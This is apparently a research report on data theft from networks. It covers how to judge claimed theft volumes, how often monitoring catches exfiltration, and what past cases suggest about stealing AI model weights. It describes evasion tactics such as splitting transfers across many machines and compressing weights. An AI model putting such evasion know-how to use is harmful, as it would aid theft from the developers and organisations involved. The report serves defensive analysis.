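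The number of bytes taken is unknown. An average repository size of 1 MB would mean 30 GB copied at 6 Mbit/s, and an average of 10 MB would mean 300 GB at 56 Mbit/s. An alarm on total traffic could easily have missed either rate. The number of repositories would have been a much clearer sign, since no programmer opens 42 a minute. A limit of 100 an hour would have stopped the script in under three minutes, although T-Mobile would have had to exempt automated jobs that copy code in bulk.

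The group kept stolen files on a rented cloud server so that police searching members' homes would not find them. According to the chats, the FBI seized the server and the group had no backup. Members hurried to download T-Mobile's code again, but T-Mobile's systems revoked the token they were using. The leader blamed the volume of downloads, writing that "cloning 30k repos four times in 24 hours isn't very normal." His explanation is plausible, but he was guessing, because he couldn't see what had triggered the revocation.

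T-Mobile told KrebsOnSecurity that its monitoring tools had detected someone using stolen credentials and that it had quickly shut down the intrusion. It also said it had no evidence that the intruder obtained anything of value. That claim is hard to reconcile with the screenshot unless T-Mobile considered the code worthless or had no record of the first download. If both accounts are broadly right, monitoring helped T-Mobile stop the last attempt, but the thieves had already downloaded everything once.

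### Arrests and later thefts

City of London Police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 in March 2022, two days after the Microsoft leak, and charged two teenagers on 1 April. Brazilian police arrested another suspected member that October. In December 2023 a British judge gave one member, aged 18, an indefinite hospital order and another, aged 17, a youth rehabilitation order. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no evidence that anyone had paid the group, though other experts said some victims had.

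Other thieves, including the BRICKSTORM intruders, have continued to target source code repositories. In October 2025 the software company Red Hat confirmed that someone had copied data from a code server its consultants used. A group calling itself the Crimson Collective claimed the theft, but Red Hat did not confirm the group's figure for how much data it took, so the case adds little to the evidence on the size of thefts.

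### How source code compares with model weights

Source code and AI model weights are both expensive to produce and easy to copy, and companies tend to keep each in a few central places. Employees and automated jobs routinely copy both, so theft through an employee's login can look like ordinary work.

Restricting access to code can slow developers down. A KrebsOnSecurity reader who said he was a developer gave the example of removing an outdated function. He would first have to search the whole company's code to see whether anyone still used it, and asking every department for permission would take time, even if the function was a security risk. Another reader replied that a supervisor in each department could run the search. Access to model weights should be easier to restrict, because most employees can use a model through a server without access to the file.

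Weights are also larger than source code, and a partial copy is less useful. A terabyte of weights is about 27 times the size of the Microsoft code that Lapsus$ published. Someone who steals the code for Bing can study it without the code for Windows, but a model generally won't work if a large part of its weights is missing. Interrupting a theft would therefore protect weights better than it protected Microsoft's code, provided that the company also cut off the thief's access. T-Mobile's thieves came back for a second copy within days, and a thief with half a model would have a strong reason to return for the rest.

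The harm from a stolen copy depends on what its new owner can do with it. Microsoft wrote that it does not rely on the secrecy of its code for security, which is a sensible policy, though saying so after a leak also served the company's interests. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* (2022) treated the Nvidia theft as much more serious and urged the US government to keep the files from Chinese companies. A rival with Bing's code would still need Microsoft's data and servers to run a comparable search engine, whereas anyone with all of an AI model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

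## How far reported volumes can be trusted

Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte from Nvidia but published only about 150 GB, so the true size of the theft could be anywhere between those figures, a nearly sevenfold range. Other figures are much less certain. In 2026 a seller claimed to have 10 petabytes from a Chinese supercomputing centre, about 1,500 times APT1's largest known theft, and almost all the evidence for that number comes from the seller.

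Many reported volumes mislead simply because the people reporting them are counting different things. Thieves also often have reasons to exaggerate, and victims have reasons to say little.

### Where the numbers go wrong

When thieves compress files before sending them, the reported size of the theft can be that of the archive or that of the unpacked files. Text and database tables often shrink to about a quarter of their size, so a 1 TB archive of tables may unpack into 4 TB. Photos and videos hardly shrink at all because their formats already compress them. The archive's size is the right one for calculating a transfer rate, while the unpacked size is better for judging how much the victim lost. Most accounts of thefts, unlike Mandiant's account of APT1, don't specify which size they report.

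Unit errors can matter even more. The security news site teiss called the Chinese data a "10-terabyte dataset", a thousandth of the claimed 10 petabytes. Sending 10 terabytes in six months takes about 5 Mbit/s, which an ordinary home connection can handle, while sending 10 petabytes in that time takes about 5 Gbit/s.

Another common error is to count everything an intruder could open as stolen. The CIA estimated that the Vault 7 theft took between 180 GB and 34 TB, and the upper figure may be a total of everything the thief could open. Screenshots are especially poor evidence of copying. Remote desktop software sends an intruder pictures of the screen, so they can take a screenshot of a directory that holds petabytes without copying any of the files.

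Duplicates inflate totals too. Companies keep the same document in shared folders, email attachments and backups, and thieves who take everything take all the copies. Criminals also resell old stolen data as new. SpyCloud, which collects stolen data to warn its owners, found that 51% of the records in criminals' lists of logins overlapped with infostealer logs it had already seen, according to Security Boulevard (2026). Even a perfect count of outgoing bytes can include duplicates if thieves copy the same files more than once, as the T-Mobile thieves apparently did.

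Missing logs can make an estimate too low or, if investigators count everything the intruder could reach, too high. Sometimes the victim has no estimate at all. *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that intruders had planted malware and stolen credentials for more than 4,500 users, and that RIKEN, the research institute that runs the machine, still did not know what had left its network. Such a victim can truthfully say that it has found no evidence of theft, as OPM may have done in July 2014.

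Record counts are hard to compare because a record can be 40 bytes or several megabytes. In August 2026, a seller called TheHatman offered employee directories from nine large companies, including 1.7 million records from McDonald's. Help Net Security's *Hacker claims millions of records stolen from corporate Azure tenants* (2026) described the volume as large. If each record were a kilobyte, the McDonald's directory would be 1.7 GB. AT&T's 50 billion call records probably took up more than a thousand times as much space, although each one was much smaller.

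TheHatman's McDonald's sample had 8,000 rows, less than half a per cent of the claimed total. Analysts judged it authentic because its format matched a standard export from Microsoft's directory software and its email domains belonged to McDonald's. But the rows had no dates, and SC Media's *McDonald’s employee records allegedly stolen from Azure* noted that the sample was too small to verify the total or the age of the data. Tata Consultancy Services, another company on the list, said that its data appeared to be more than four years old and that it had found no credible evidence of a breach.

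### What victims have to disclose

Breach-notification rules mostly cover the people affected, so they don't fill the gap in evidence about data volume. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation reporting a breach to its regulator must give, where possible, the categories and approximate numbers of people and records affected. In the United States, healthcare organisations must tell the Department of Health and Human Services how many people were affected. State laws mainly cover whom a company must warn and which kinds of personal data trigger the warning. A securities rule adopted in 2023 requires public companies to describe the nature, scope and timing of a serious incident and its likely effect on the business.

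None of these rules requires a breached organization to report how many bytes were stolen. This is reasonable given their purpose, since someone whose Social Security number has leaked doesn't benefit from knowing the file's size. But even when an organization complies fully, outsiders may have to guess the volume from the number of people affected, as they must with Equifax. If thieves take source code that contains no personal data, the privacy rules may not apply.

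Victims rarely disclose more about how much data was taken than the rules require, because a large figure can frighten customers and help plaintiffs, and an early figure may turn out to be wrong. Thieves benefit from claiming a large figure because it raises the price of the data or the pressure on the victim to pay. A group that wants repeat business risks its reputation by exaggerating, but a victim without logs can't tell when it does.

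### Ten petabytes from Tianjin

On 4 February 2026, someone offered data from China's National Supercomputing Center on a criminal forum. SpyCloud's *February Cybercrime Update* (2026) traced the samples to the centre's site in Tianjin. On 6 February, an account called FlamingChina posted samples on Telegram, and CNN brought the story to a wide audience in April. Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* reported that CNN could not verify where the data came from. It also reported that the centre serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies.

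Marc Hofer, a security researcher, contacted someone on Telegram who said they were responsible. As Hofer's blog netaskari reported in *NSCC hack*, this person said that they had got in through a compromised VPN domain controller, and that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, had then extracted 10 petabytes over about six months. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the average rate would have been

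8 × 10 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 5.1 Gbit/s

day and night, or about 55 TB a day. At that speed, APT1's 6.5 TB would have taken less than three hours. Any pause would have meant going faster the rest of the time.

Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that the thief reduced the risk of an alert by pulling the data to many servers, since defenders are less likely to notice small flows than one large one. This would work against an alarm that counts bytes by destination. If 10,000 machines had shared the load, each would have received only about 5.5 GB a day. But the total leaving the centre would have been the same, and a defender measuring it would still have seen 5 Gbit/s.

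Whether 5 Gbit/s would stand out depends on the centre's normal traffic, which is not public. It would take up half of a 10 Gbit/s connection but only a twentieth of the 100 Gbit/s connections that large research centres often have. The theft would equal about 9 GB per day for each of the 6,000 clients, which is not much for people who download the results of physics simulations. A supercomputing centre is therefore one of the few places where a theft this fast could plausibly go unnoticed, though the daily total would still have been higher than usual for half a year.

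Ten petabytes would also be hard to store, since it would fill 500 hard drives of 20 TB each. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) quotes vx-underground, an archivist of malware, who put the cost of renting that much space at about $43,000 a month for slow storage and $150,000 for fast. That cost counts against the claim if the thief rented storage, but the seller told Hofer that the data was on the botnet itself. A botnet of 10,000 hijacked machines would need a terabyte of free space on each, about the whole capacity of a good laptop. With 100 GB on each, the thief would need 100,000 machines, plus spares for those that their owners switch off or repair.

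The seller would also have to deliver the data. A buyer with a 1 Gbit/s connection would need about two and a half years to download it all.

The experts who examined the samples mostly thought they were real. Cary said they were "exactly what I would expect to see from the supercomputing center". Hofer reached a similar view in netaskari's *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, after looking at a few gigabytes that included radar data, weapons simulations and a 2025 test report marked as classified for ten years. Many of the documents were from 2024 and 2025, so a repackaged old leak is less likely. Hofer wrote "We don't know" about the volume. He thought someone would probably have noticed such a constant flow of data eventually, that an insider might have helped, and that the sellers might be overstating the amount to raise the price.

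Hofer later saw a screenshot of the botnet's storage that showed roughly the claimed amount. He came to think the operation was more likely real than fake, but said the image was not "irrefutable proof". A screenshot is easy to forge, and even a genuine one would show how much space the files took up, not what they contained.

The samples can't show how much data the seller had. If they came to 5 GB, they were one part in two million of the claimed total, and the seller chose them. A buyer could learn more by picking files at random from the seller's full list. If the buyer picked ten, someone who held only half of the files would have about one chance in a thousand of having all ten. This test would work only after the centre had shut the seller out, because the seller claimed to still have access and could have fetched any missing files on request.

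The reported asking prices also look inconsistent, and Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach* (2026), a post on an aerospace blog, treats this as a reason for scepticism. SpyCloud reported that the whole dataset was offered for 10 Monero, a cryptocurrency, or about $320. Hofer reported $3,000 just to see the list of files, and CNN reported hundreds of thousands of dollars for everything. The $320 figure is probably a mistake, since it puts one Monero at $32, far below its price in recent years. If $320 was the price of one Monero, 10 would come to $3,200, close to Hofer's figure for the list. The remaining gap between the price of a preview and the price of the full set is normal for this kind of sale.

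*Alleged 10 Petabyte Data Theft From China's Tianjin Supercomputing Hub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities had not confirmed a breach by 10 April, and there appears to have been no official confirmation since. The samples are decent evidence that someone got into the centre's systems, but they barely support the 10-petabyte figure. A thief who had taken only 10 TB, at 5 Mbit/s, could have produced every sample the experts described.

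### Other claims from 2026

Several victims of smaller alleged thefts have responded publicly, but none of them has confirmed a volume.

| Alleged victim | Claimed volume | What the victim has said |
|---|---|---|
| Anne Arundel County, Maryland | 2.6 TB | Someone copied "certain files" |
| FBI | 2 to 3 TB | It is investigating |
| McDonald's | 293 GB | No confirmation by late November |
| GoDaddy | 37.5 GB | It is investigating |

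Anne Arundel County found suspicious activity on its network on 28 August. Cybernews' *Ransomware gang puts 2.6TB of sensitive Maryland government data up for sale* (2026) reports that the Rhysida ransomware group later claimed to have 2.6 TB in 814,500 files and advertised them for 25 bitcoin, or about $2 million. That averages 3.2 MB a file, which is plausible for a collection that supposedly includes tens of thousands of medical faxes. The county said only that an intruder had copied files from a limited number of systems. This neither confirms nor rules out the claimed volume, because a single file server can hold 2.6 TB but the intruder could have copied far less.

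A fuller account may take a long time. In October 2026, the county was only about to start sending letters to people potentially affected by a different attack that had ended in February 2025.

There is more evidence for the claim about the FBI, but not for the amount of data taken. On 22 September the extortion group ShinyHunters said it had stolen data on almost all FBI agents and on people who had applied for jobs there. It claimed to have 2-3TB (Washenko, 2026, *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have 2-3TB of sensitive information about FBI employees*). The group released a sample covering about 5,000 people. Reporters compared some entries with credit records and data from earlier breaches and found at least ten apparent matches, but could not establish where the data had come from (Reuters, *Hackers claim to have breached FBI, stolen data on thousands of employees*).

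Matching a Social Security number against an earlier breach confirms the number is correct, but also shows that a criminal could have got it from that breach. The job descriptions are better evidence, because a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that some were correct, and agents' assignments are harder to find in commercial data. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck pointed out in SC Media's *FBI probes ShinyHunters claims of massive agent data theft* that the sample did not establish when the records were obtained or whether they came from FBI systems.

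A table of a million employees and applicants would take up only 1 GB at a kilobyte per person, so a theft of 2 TB would have to include many documents. It may have, since *ShinyHunters says it won’t publish FBI data* (DiMolfetta, 2026) mentions reports of medical records among the stolen material. But outsiders may never be able to check, because the group announced on 28 September that it would not publish the data and had never planned to. According to Cybernews' *ShinyHunters says it “never intended or planned to” publish FBI data*, the group called the affair a "marketing campaign" to protect its business.

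A marketing campaign gives ShinyHunters a clear reason to exaggerate, even though the group had said it was not after money. The FBI says ShinyHunters and its associates have collected at least $70 million in extortion payments since 2025, and future victims are more likely to pay a group they believe has stolen data from the FBI. Cybernews' *ShinyHunters insists it is “fine” after FBI arrests alleged leader* reports that, around the start of October, the FBI had still not confirmed the full scope of the claim.

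The McDonald's claim is the weakest of the four. According to Cybernews' *McDonald’s Amazon servers attacked, hackers say they stole customer data*, a new group called Inception said in November that it had taken 605,230 files from the company's Amazon storage and internal tools, but it provided no samples. The average of 484 kilobytes a file is unremarkable, but this supports the claim only very slightly, since anyone inventing a theft could choose a file count and a total size that fit together.

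McDonald's Japan confirmed a breach that month, but this does little to support Inception's claim. According to Playtech.ro's *McDonald’s, victima unui atac cibernetic* (2026), the company said the intruders had reached purchase histories and location data but no names, email addresses or phone numbers. Inception claimed to have all three, so it was probably describing something else.

Inception claimed to have taken 37.5 GB from GoDaddy, which sells internet domains, and released an archive of that size. But TechRadar's *Hackers claim major GoDaddy data breach* reports that much of it was recordings and documents from about 2020 to 2024, possibly from an old backup, and that nearly 10 GB was personal photos and videos. Okta, which makes login software, noticed that companies on Inception's list had previously appeared on ShinyHunters' leak site. Inception denies any connection, but if the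 two groups were advertising the same thefts, adding up their claims would count the data twice.

These cases don't provide a standard discount for thieves' claims about how much they took. Inception published everything it claimed from GoDaddy, Lapsus$ about 15% of what it claimed from Nvidia, and Sony's attackers perhaps 0.2% of the 100 TB they claimed. A low share is weak evidence that the thieves exaggerated, because the share published also depends on whether the victim paid, whether the group was still negotiating, and how hard the files are to host.

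### Grading a figure

A reader who comes across a figure for the size of a theft can assess it in seven steps:

1. Trace the figure to whoever gave it first. Ten newspapers repeating one seller are still one source.
2. Convert it to bytes and note whether the data was compressed. If there is only a count of records, calculate the volume for a small and a large plausible record and keep both results.
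3. Find out whether it covers what the intruders could reach, what they sent out or what they published.
4. Divide it by the number of files or people to see whether the average size suits the material. Then divide it by the shortest and longest plausible transfer windows to see whether the victim's connection could have carried it and the thieves could have stored it.
5. Check who chose the samples, how recent they are and whether an older leak could have supplied them.
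6. Consider who gains if people believe the number, and whether that person's earlier figures held up.
7. Give the figure a grade, and quote the grade along with the figure.

Four grades are enough for most purposes.

| Grade | Evidence | Example | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A measurement with a method that outsiders can check | APT1's 6.5 TB comes closest | As an estimate |
| B | A figure from someone with access to the evidence, or a count of authentic published files | 614 GB from the Navy contractor; 150 GB from Nvidia | As an estimate, or as a minimum if it counts published files |
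| C | A thief's claim that passes the arithmetic, about a theft that the victim has confirmed | 2.6 TB from Anne Arundel County | As a possible size, never as a minimum |
| D | Any other claim by a thief | 10 petabytes from Tianjin; 293 GB from McDonald's | Not in averages or records of the largest theft |

The grade rates the reported volume, not whether the theft happened. Someone probably did break into the Tianjin centre, but the 10-petabyte figure would still get a D. A grade can change with new evidence. If Anne Arundel County's investigators found logs showing that 2.6 TB had left the network and the county announced the total, the figure would move from C to B. Publishing the logs would raise it to an A.

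## How often monitoring detects data leaving a network

Most of the thefts described so far are famous because monitoring failed, so they can't show how often it works. Nobody can calculate a true detection rate, because there is no count of all attempts that includes those defenders stopped and those nobody has found. The closest substitutes are statistics from companies that investigate real break-ins, and tests in which companies run imitation attacks on their own networks, where they know about every attempt.

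### Who discovers intrusions, and how soon

Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Outsiders warned them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%. The share found by victims rose nine percentage points from 2024, while the share reported by outsiders fell by the same amount, from 43%. Intruders stayed for a median of nine days when victims found them and 25 days when an outsider told the victim.

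In the targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated, 52% of victims found evidence themselves. Some of them may have found evidence other than data leaving their network, so the share who saw their own data leaving is at most 52%. The figure doesn't cover other attacks.

Verizon, the American telephone company, publishes an annual breach report with a much larger sample. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) gives the sample as more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that intruders got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of them, close to Mandiant's 32%. Mandiant's clients therefore seem to have been attacked in fairly typical ways, but they may not have been typical at detecting attacks.

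*Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, from ASIS International, reports that IBM's 2026 study found a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, while Mandiant's median dwell time was 14 days. IBM's figure includes the time needed to end a breach after discovering it, and a few long breaches can raise a mean far above the median. For example, if seven intrusions lasted 14 days each and three lasted 790 days each, the median would be 14 days and the mean 247.

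### How much of the fall in dwell time is due to ransomware

The median dwell time reported by Mandiant fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Fixed Intel. Ransomware probably explains much of the fall, because it reveals the intruders within days even when the victim's monitoring is poor.

The 2025 figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases and 14% of all cases. Even if every announcement came from a ransomware group, ransomware can have made up no more than

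0.14 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 32%

of the total. Suppose that the other 68% of intrusions lasted as long as those of 2015, and that every ransomware case was shorter than the overall median. The overall median would then fall about 26% of the way up a list of the other cases, ordered from shortest to longest, because (50 − 32) ÷ 68 ≈ 0.26.

For that case to last only 14 days, about a quarter of the intrusions in 2015 would have had to end within two weeks, although half lasted more than 146 days. Durations would have had to vary unusually widely. If dwell times in 2015 followed a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with about two-thirds between one month and 22 months, ransomware alone would have lowered the median to about 57 days. That spread is an assumption, but the calculation suggests that ransomware explains a large part of the fall and that something else also contributed.

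Better detection may explain the fall in the median time to discover an intrusion, but so may a change in the non-espionage attackers Mandiant investigates. The median for espionage in 2025 was 122 days, not far below the 2015 median for all cases. If most of Mandiant's cases in 2015 were espionage, victims of espionage have become only slightly faster at discovering it.

Mandiant attributes the recent rise to a change in the mix of cases. Espionage groups grew from 8% to 16% of the groups it observed, and it handled many cases of North Koreans working in companies' IT departments, which had the same 122-day median. The three-day rise is therefore weak evidence that defenders got worse.

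The median could rise further if criminals stop encrypting files. Help Net Security's *The era of the Digital Parasite* (2026) reports that the share of malicious files able to encrypt data for extortion fell from 21% in 2024 to 12.94% in 2025, based on the security company Picus's analysis of more than 1.1 million files. This is only indirect evidence of how thefts have changed, because the analysis counts malware samples rather than attacks, and thieves who copy data with ordinary tools may leave no malware to count.

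### Simulated attacks on working networks

Picus Security sells software that companies use to simulate attacks on their own systems, and it pools the results in an annual *Blue Report*. Its *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) covers more than 338 million simulations between January and June 2026.

Picus Security's *Blue Report 2024* (2024) defines its main scores as the percentages of simulated attacks that a company's defences blocked, logged or raised an alert about. Picus gives a separate blocking score for data theft. The 2025 score comes from Picus Security (2025), and the 2026 score comes from Mitchell's *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence* (2026).

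| Year | All attacks blocked | All attacks logged | All attacks that raised an alert | Data thefts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 59% | 37% | 16% | 18% |
| 2024 | 69% | 54% | 12% | 9% |
| 2025 | 62% | 54% | 14% | 3% |
| 2026 | 69% | 58% | 14% | 7% |

These figures suggest that companies rarely block a theft automatically. They are weaker evidence of how often anyone notices one, because the alert score covers every kind of attack. An alert score of 14% also doesn't mean that 86% of successful attacks went unnoticed. If the 2026 scores cover the same simulations, 31% of attacks succeeded and 14% raised an alert. Those alerts could all have been for blocked attacks or all for successful ones, so defenders were alerted to between 0% and 45% of the successful attacks.

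The blocking score for data theft is also too strict a test for very large thefts. A defender who notices and cuts off a transfer after an hour has not blocked it, but at 100 Mbit/s the thief has taken only 45 GB, less than 5% of a terabyte. The scores also count simulations rather than bytes, so a test that sends one small file counts as much as one that sends a large archive. An alarm on outbound volume should catch a far larger share of terabyte thefts than of small ones.

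The blocking rate also depends on how exfiltration is defined. In 2024, defences blocked 9% of data exfiltration when it was classed as a type of attack, but 31% when it was classed as one of the tactics in MITRE's catalogue. The higher figure probably includes exfiltration steps within longer attacks.

Some of Picus's results are hard to interpret. In 2024 the aviation industry raised alerts on 84% of attacks but logged only 68%, so Picus evidently counts some alerts that have no log entry. Alerts in North America fell from 37% to 10% in a year, and the blocking score for education dropped by 30 points in 2026. Companies' defences seldom change that much in a year, so different customers or simulations may explain some of these swings. Changes in the data theft score are therefore weak evidence of a trend.

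Picus benefits when defences look poor, since it recommends continuous testing as the remedy. Its customers are also not a random sample. They may take security more seriously than most companies, which would make the scores too high, or they may have bought the tests because they knew they had problems, which would make the scores too low. The main advantage of simulations is that the tester knows when an attack took place even if no alarm went off.

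The tests also help explain why a recorded attack may not raise an alert. Underhill (2026), in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, reports that performance problems accounted for 49% of faults in detection rules, and problems with collecting logs for 41%. A rule can perform badly because it searches too many logs or too long a period. In 2024 the most common fault was a setting that saves space by merging similar log entries but loses data. This could make theft particularly hard to detect if the lost data include the size of each transfer.

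### Ten months inside NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

Few people read the logs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of the agency's robotic space missions. In April 2018, the lab discovered that an intruder had taken over an outside user's account. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019) found that the intruder had moved around the network undetected for about ten months and taken 23 files, totaling about 500 MB. Two of the files contained export-controlled information about the Mars Science Laboratory mission.

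The intruder targeted a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, connected to the network without authorisation. JPL had not properly separated its outside partners' systems, which let the intruder move between them and reach two of the laboratory's three main networks. In May 2018, NASA's Johnson Space Center disconnected itself from the shared gateway because it feared the intruder could reach the systems used for human spaceflight.

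JPL required system administrators to review their logs regularly and also collected logs in a central system. Nine of the 11 administrators the inspector general's staff interviewed thought they no longer had to review logs once the logs had gone to the central system. Eight said they couldn't review them because they had no access to that system. But the central security team regarded the administrators as the first line of defence. The team also had no way to check that the system was receiving all the logs it should.

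Counting bytes would not have helped much to detect this theft. The intruder took 500 MB over ten months, an average of about 1.6 MB a day, or roughly one phone photograph every two days. Even taken all at once, 500 MB would probably have been too little to stand out in a simple ranking by bytes. The unauthorised computer and the unusual movements of an outside user's account were much better clues.

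### Thefts that defenders did notice

In 2011, intruders using Chinese internet addresses gained full control of 18 JPL servers. JPL detected them after two weeks, much sooner than it detected the 2018 intruder. Its intrusion detection logs showed that they had sent 87 GB to their own addresses, 174 times as much as the 2018 intruder took. They sent an average of 6.2 GB a day, or 0.6 Mbit/s.

If one server had sent all of it, the extra traffic would have set off the alarm on the hypothetical server in the first section. If all 18 had sent equal shares, each would have sent only about 0.35 GB more a day. The NASA Office of Inspector General does not link the discovery to an alarm about outgoing data, and JPL may have added up the bytes only afterwards. The case therefore shows that JPL could measure a theft from its own logs, but not that outgoing traffic led to the discovery.

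The detection of the first intruder at OPM was a clearer success, because someone noticed the data leaving. The agency then took 68 days to remove the intruder, mostly because it chose to watch them first. T-Mobile responded faster and, according to the thieves, cut them off within about 24 hours, but they had already made one full copy of its code.

The traffic at OPM was unusual because of the time of day, and the traffic at T-Mobile probably because of the number of repositories. Neither feature depended on the total size of the traffic, so neither case is evidence that an alarm on outbound bytes alone would stop a theft of a terabyte.

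### Which thefts are missing from the record

Companies rarely publish details of thefts they prevented. If no personal data left the network, they may have nobody to notify, and a public account could help the next thief avoid the same alarm. The published cases therefore make monitoring look less effective than it is. They also make thefts look larger and longer, because the unpublished cases are those that defenders stopped early.

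The record leaves out undiscovered thefts, which biases it in the opposite direction by making detection look more common and dwell times look shorter than they are. The missing thefts probably include many small ones and thefts by spies, who have no reason to announce what they took.

These two errors may not cancel out. In a hypothetical country, alarms stop 300 thefts in a year, and victims discover another 200 too late to stop them. Companies publish 5% of the thefts they stopped and half of those they discovered too late. The public record then contains 15 successes and 100 failures, a success rate of 13%.

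The true rate at which alarms stop thefts depends on how many thefts nobody discovered. With 100 undiscovered thefts, alarms stopped 300 of 600 attempts, or 50%, but with 1,700 they stopped 300 of 2,200, or 14%. The public record would be the same in both cases, so collecting more famous thefts cannot show how well monitoring works.

Investigators' statistics have other gaps, which the table lists along with these two.

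| What the record leaves out | Effect on the apparent detection rate | Effect on apparent dwell times |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts that defenders stopped early | Too low | Too long |
| Thefts that nobody has discovered | Too high | Too short |
| Intrusions that victims handled without outside investigators | Probably too low | Probably too long |
| The earliest traces of an intrusion, lost when logs expire | None | Too short |

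Thefts that the thieves announce, such as ransomware attacks, avoid part of this problem because they become known whether or not the victim's monitoring worked. A study could check, for every ransomware attack in which thieves copied data, whether the victim received an alert about the transfer before the encryption began. It would still miss attacks that defenders stopped before the thieves announced them, and it would need traffic logs that many victims don't keep. The results would also apply mainly to thieves who act quickly rather than to spies who work slowly.

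## How well these thefts predict the theft of AI model weights

Past thefts are a fairly good guide to who might steal a model's weights and how, but a weaker guide to whether the owner would notice. A server that holds weights may normally send out so little data that a defender could spot or block a transfer that OPM or Sony would have missed.

### How large the target is

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish how large those models are, but developers of open models, which anyone can download, do. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. This gives a realistic size for the calculations below.

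The size of the file depends on how many bytes store each parameter. Mistral Large 4 takes up 2.1 TB at two bytes per parameter and 1.05 TB at one. One byte is realistic, since NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists the model's predecessor in an eight-bit format, which comes to about 675 GB. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, warns that a thief might copy only four bits of each parameter and still have a model that works decently. That would reduce the Mistral Large 4 file to about 525 GB.

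The table compares these sizes with two rates from earlier cases. APT1's largest theft averaged about 2 Mbit/s over ten months. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that DarkSide had taken nearly 100 GB from Colonial Pipeline in two hours, or about 111 Mbit/s, though this rate is much less certain.

| Bytes per parameter | File size | Time at APT1's average rate | Time at Colonial Pipeline's reported rate |
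|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 TB | 98 days | 42 hours |
| 1 | 1.05 TB | 49 days | 21 hours |
| 0.5 | 525 GB | 25 days | 10.5 hours |

Thieves reached these speeds on other companies' networks, and a particular AI developer's network might allow much higher or lower ones. At these speeds, a theft of this size would fit easily into a typical intrusion. The median espionage case in Mandiant's 2025 investigations lasted 122 days, more than twice as long as the slower transfer of 1.05 TB.

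Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple formula for the thief's chance of finishing. If the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, and the transfer takes T days, the chance of success is

(1 − p)ᵀ

With a 1% daily chance of detection, the 49-day transfer succeeds 61% of the time and the 21-hour transfer 99%. With a 5% chance, the figures are 8% and 96%. The formula strongly favors fast transfers because it assumes they are no more likely to be detected per day than slow ones. In Caulfield's model, the transfer rate sets off the alarm, which is more realistic. At the rate reported for the Colonial Pipeline theft, the thief would send 1.2 TB a day.

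### Where the comparison holds

Thieves have taken more than 1.05 TB from a single victim before. APT1 took about six times that much from one victim, and the ransomware group exposed in Ukraine took 1.4 TB from another. The likely thieves of model weights are also familiar. RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with criminal syndicates and insiders in the middle.

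The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one. Linwei Ding had permission to read the files he took from Google, and some employees of AI companies need to work with model weights. According to a US Department of Defense report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted after taking data. Teixeira's colleagues had also noticed worrying behaviour before his arrest.

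RAND used past incidents to decide which threats to include. It listed 38 methods an attacker could use to get at weights and looked for a real attack in which each had worked. The precedents it found include the Vault 7 leak, the Capital One breach and Lapsus$'s theft from Microsoft. If RAND found no public example of a method, it kept the method only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several said it had happened in secret. The experts then helped score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale of one to five. RAND disregarded an opinion that a method was infeasible if attackers of that class had already used it.

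This is a sound use of famous cases, because one success proves that a method can work, even though nobody knows how many attempts failed. But this approach means RAND's scores contain almost no information about how long a theft would take or whether anyone would notice the data leaving. RAND also warns that the public record understates the threat. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

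### Where weights differ

Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy of a model is far less valuable than a complete one. By contrast, a thief who took half of OPM's files would still have had the records of more than ten million people.

RAND is more cautious, and suggests that even a quarter of a "mixture of experts" model might have dangerous capabilities. In these models, which include many large ones, only some of the parameters work on each piece of text. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion of its parameters at a time, or about 5%. A thief could not take only those 52 billion, because the selection changes as the model processes the text. How much of a model a thief would need is not known, and probably varies from model to model.

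Weights can also be easier to monitor than ordinary company data, because the servers that answer customers' questions may send out little besides text. Brown and colleagues describe a typical text user who receives ten pages of 500 words a day, which is about 30 KB at six bytes a word. A hypothetical service with a million such users and 1,000 machines would send out 30 GB a day, or about 30 MB per machine.

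If one of those machines sent out 21 GB a day, APT1's average, its output would be about 700 times the normal level. If the thief divided the theft equally among all 1,000 machines, each machine's output would still rise by about 70%. By contrast, APT1 could have hidden its theft almost completely by spreading it across fifty ordinary office servers.

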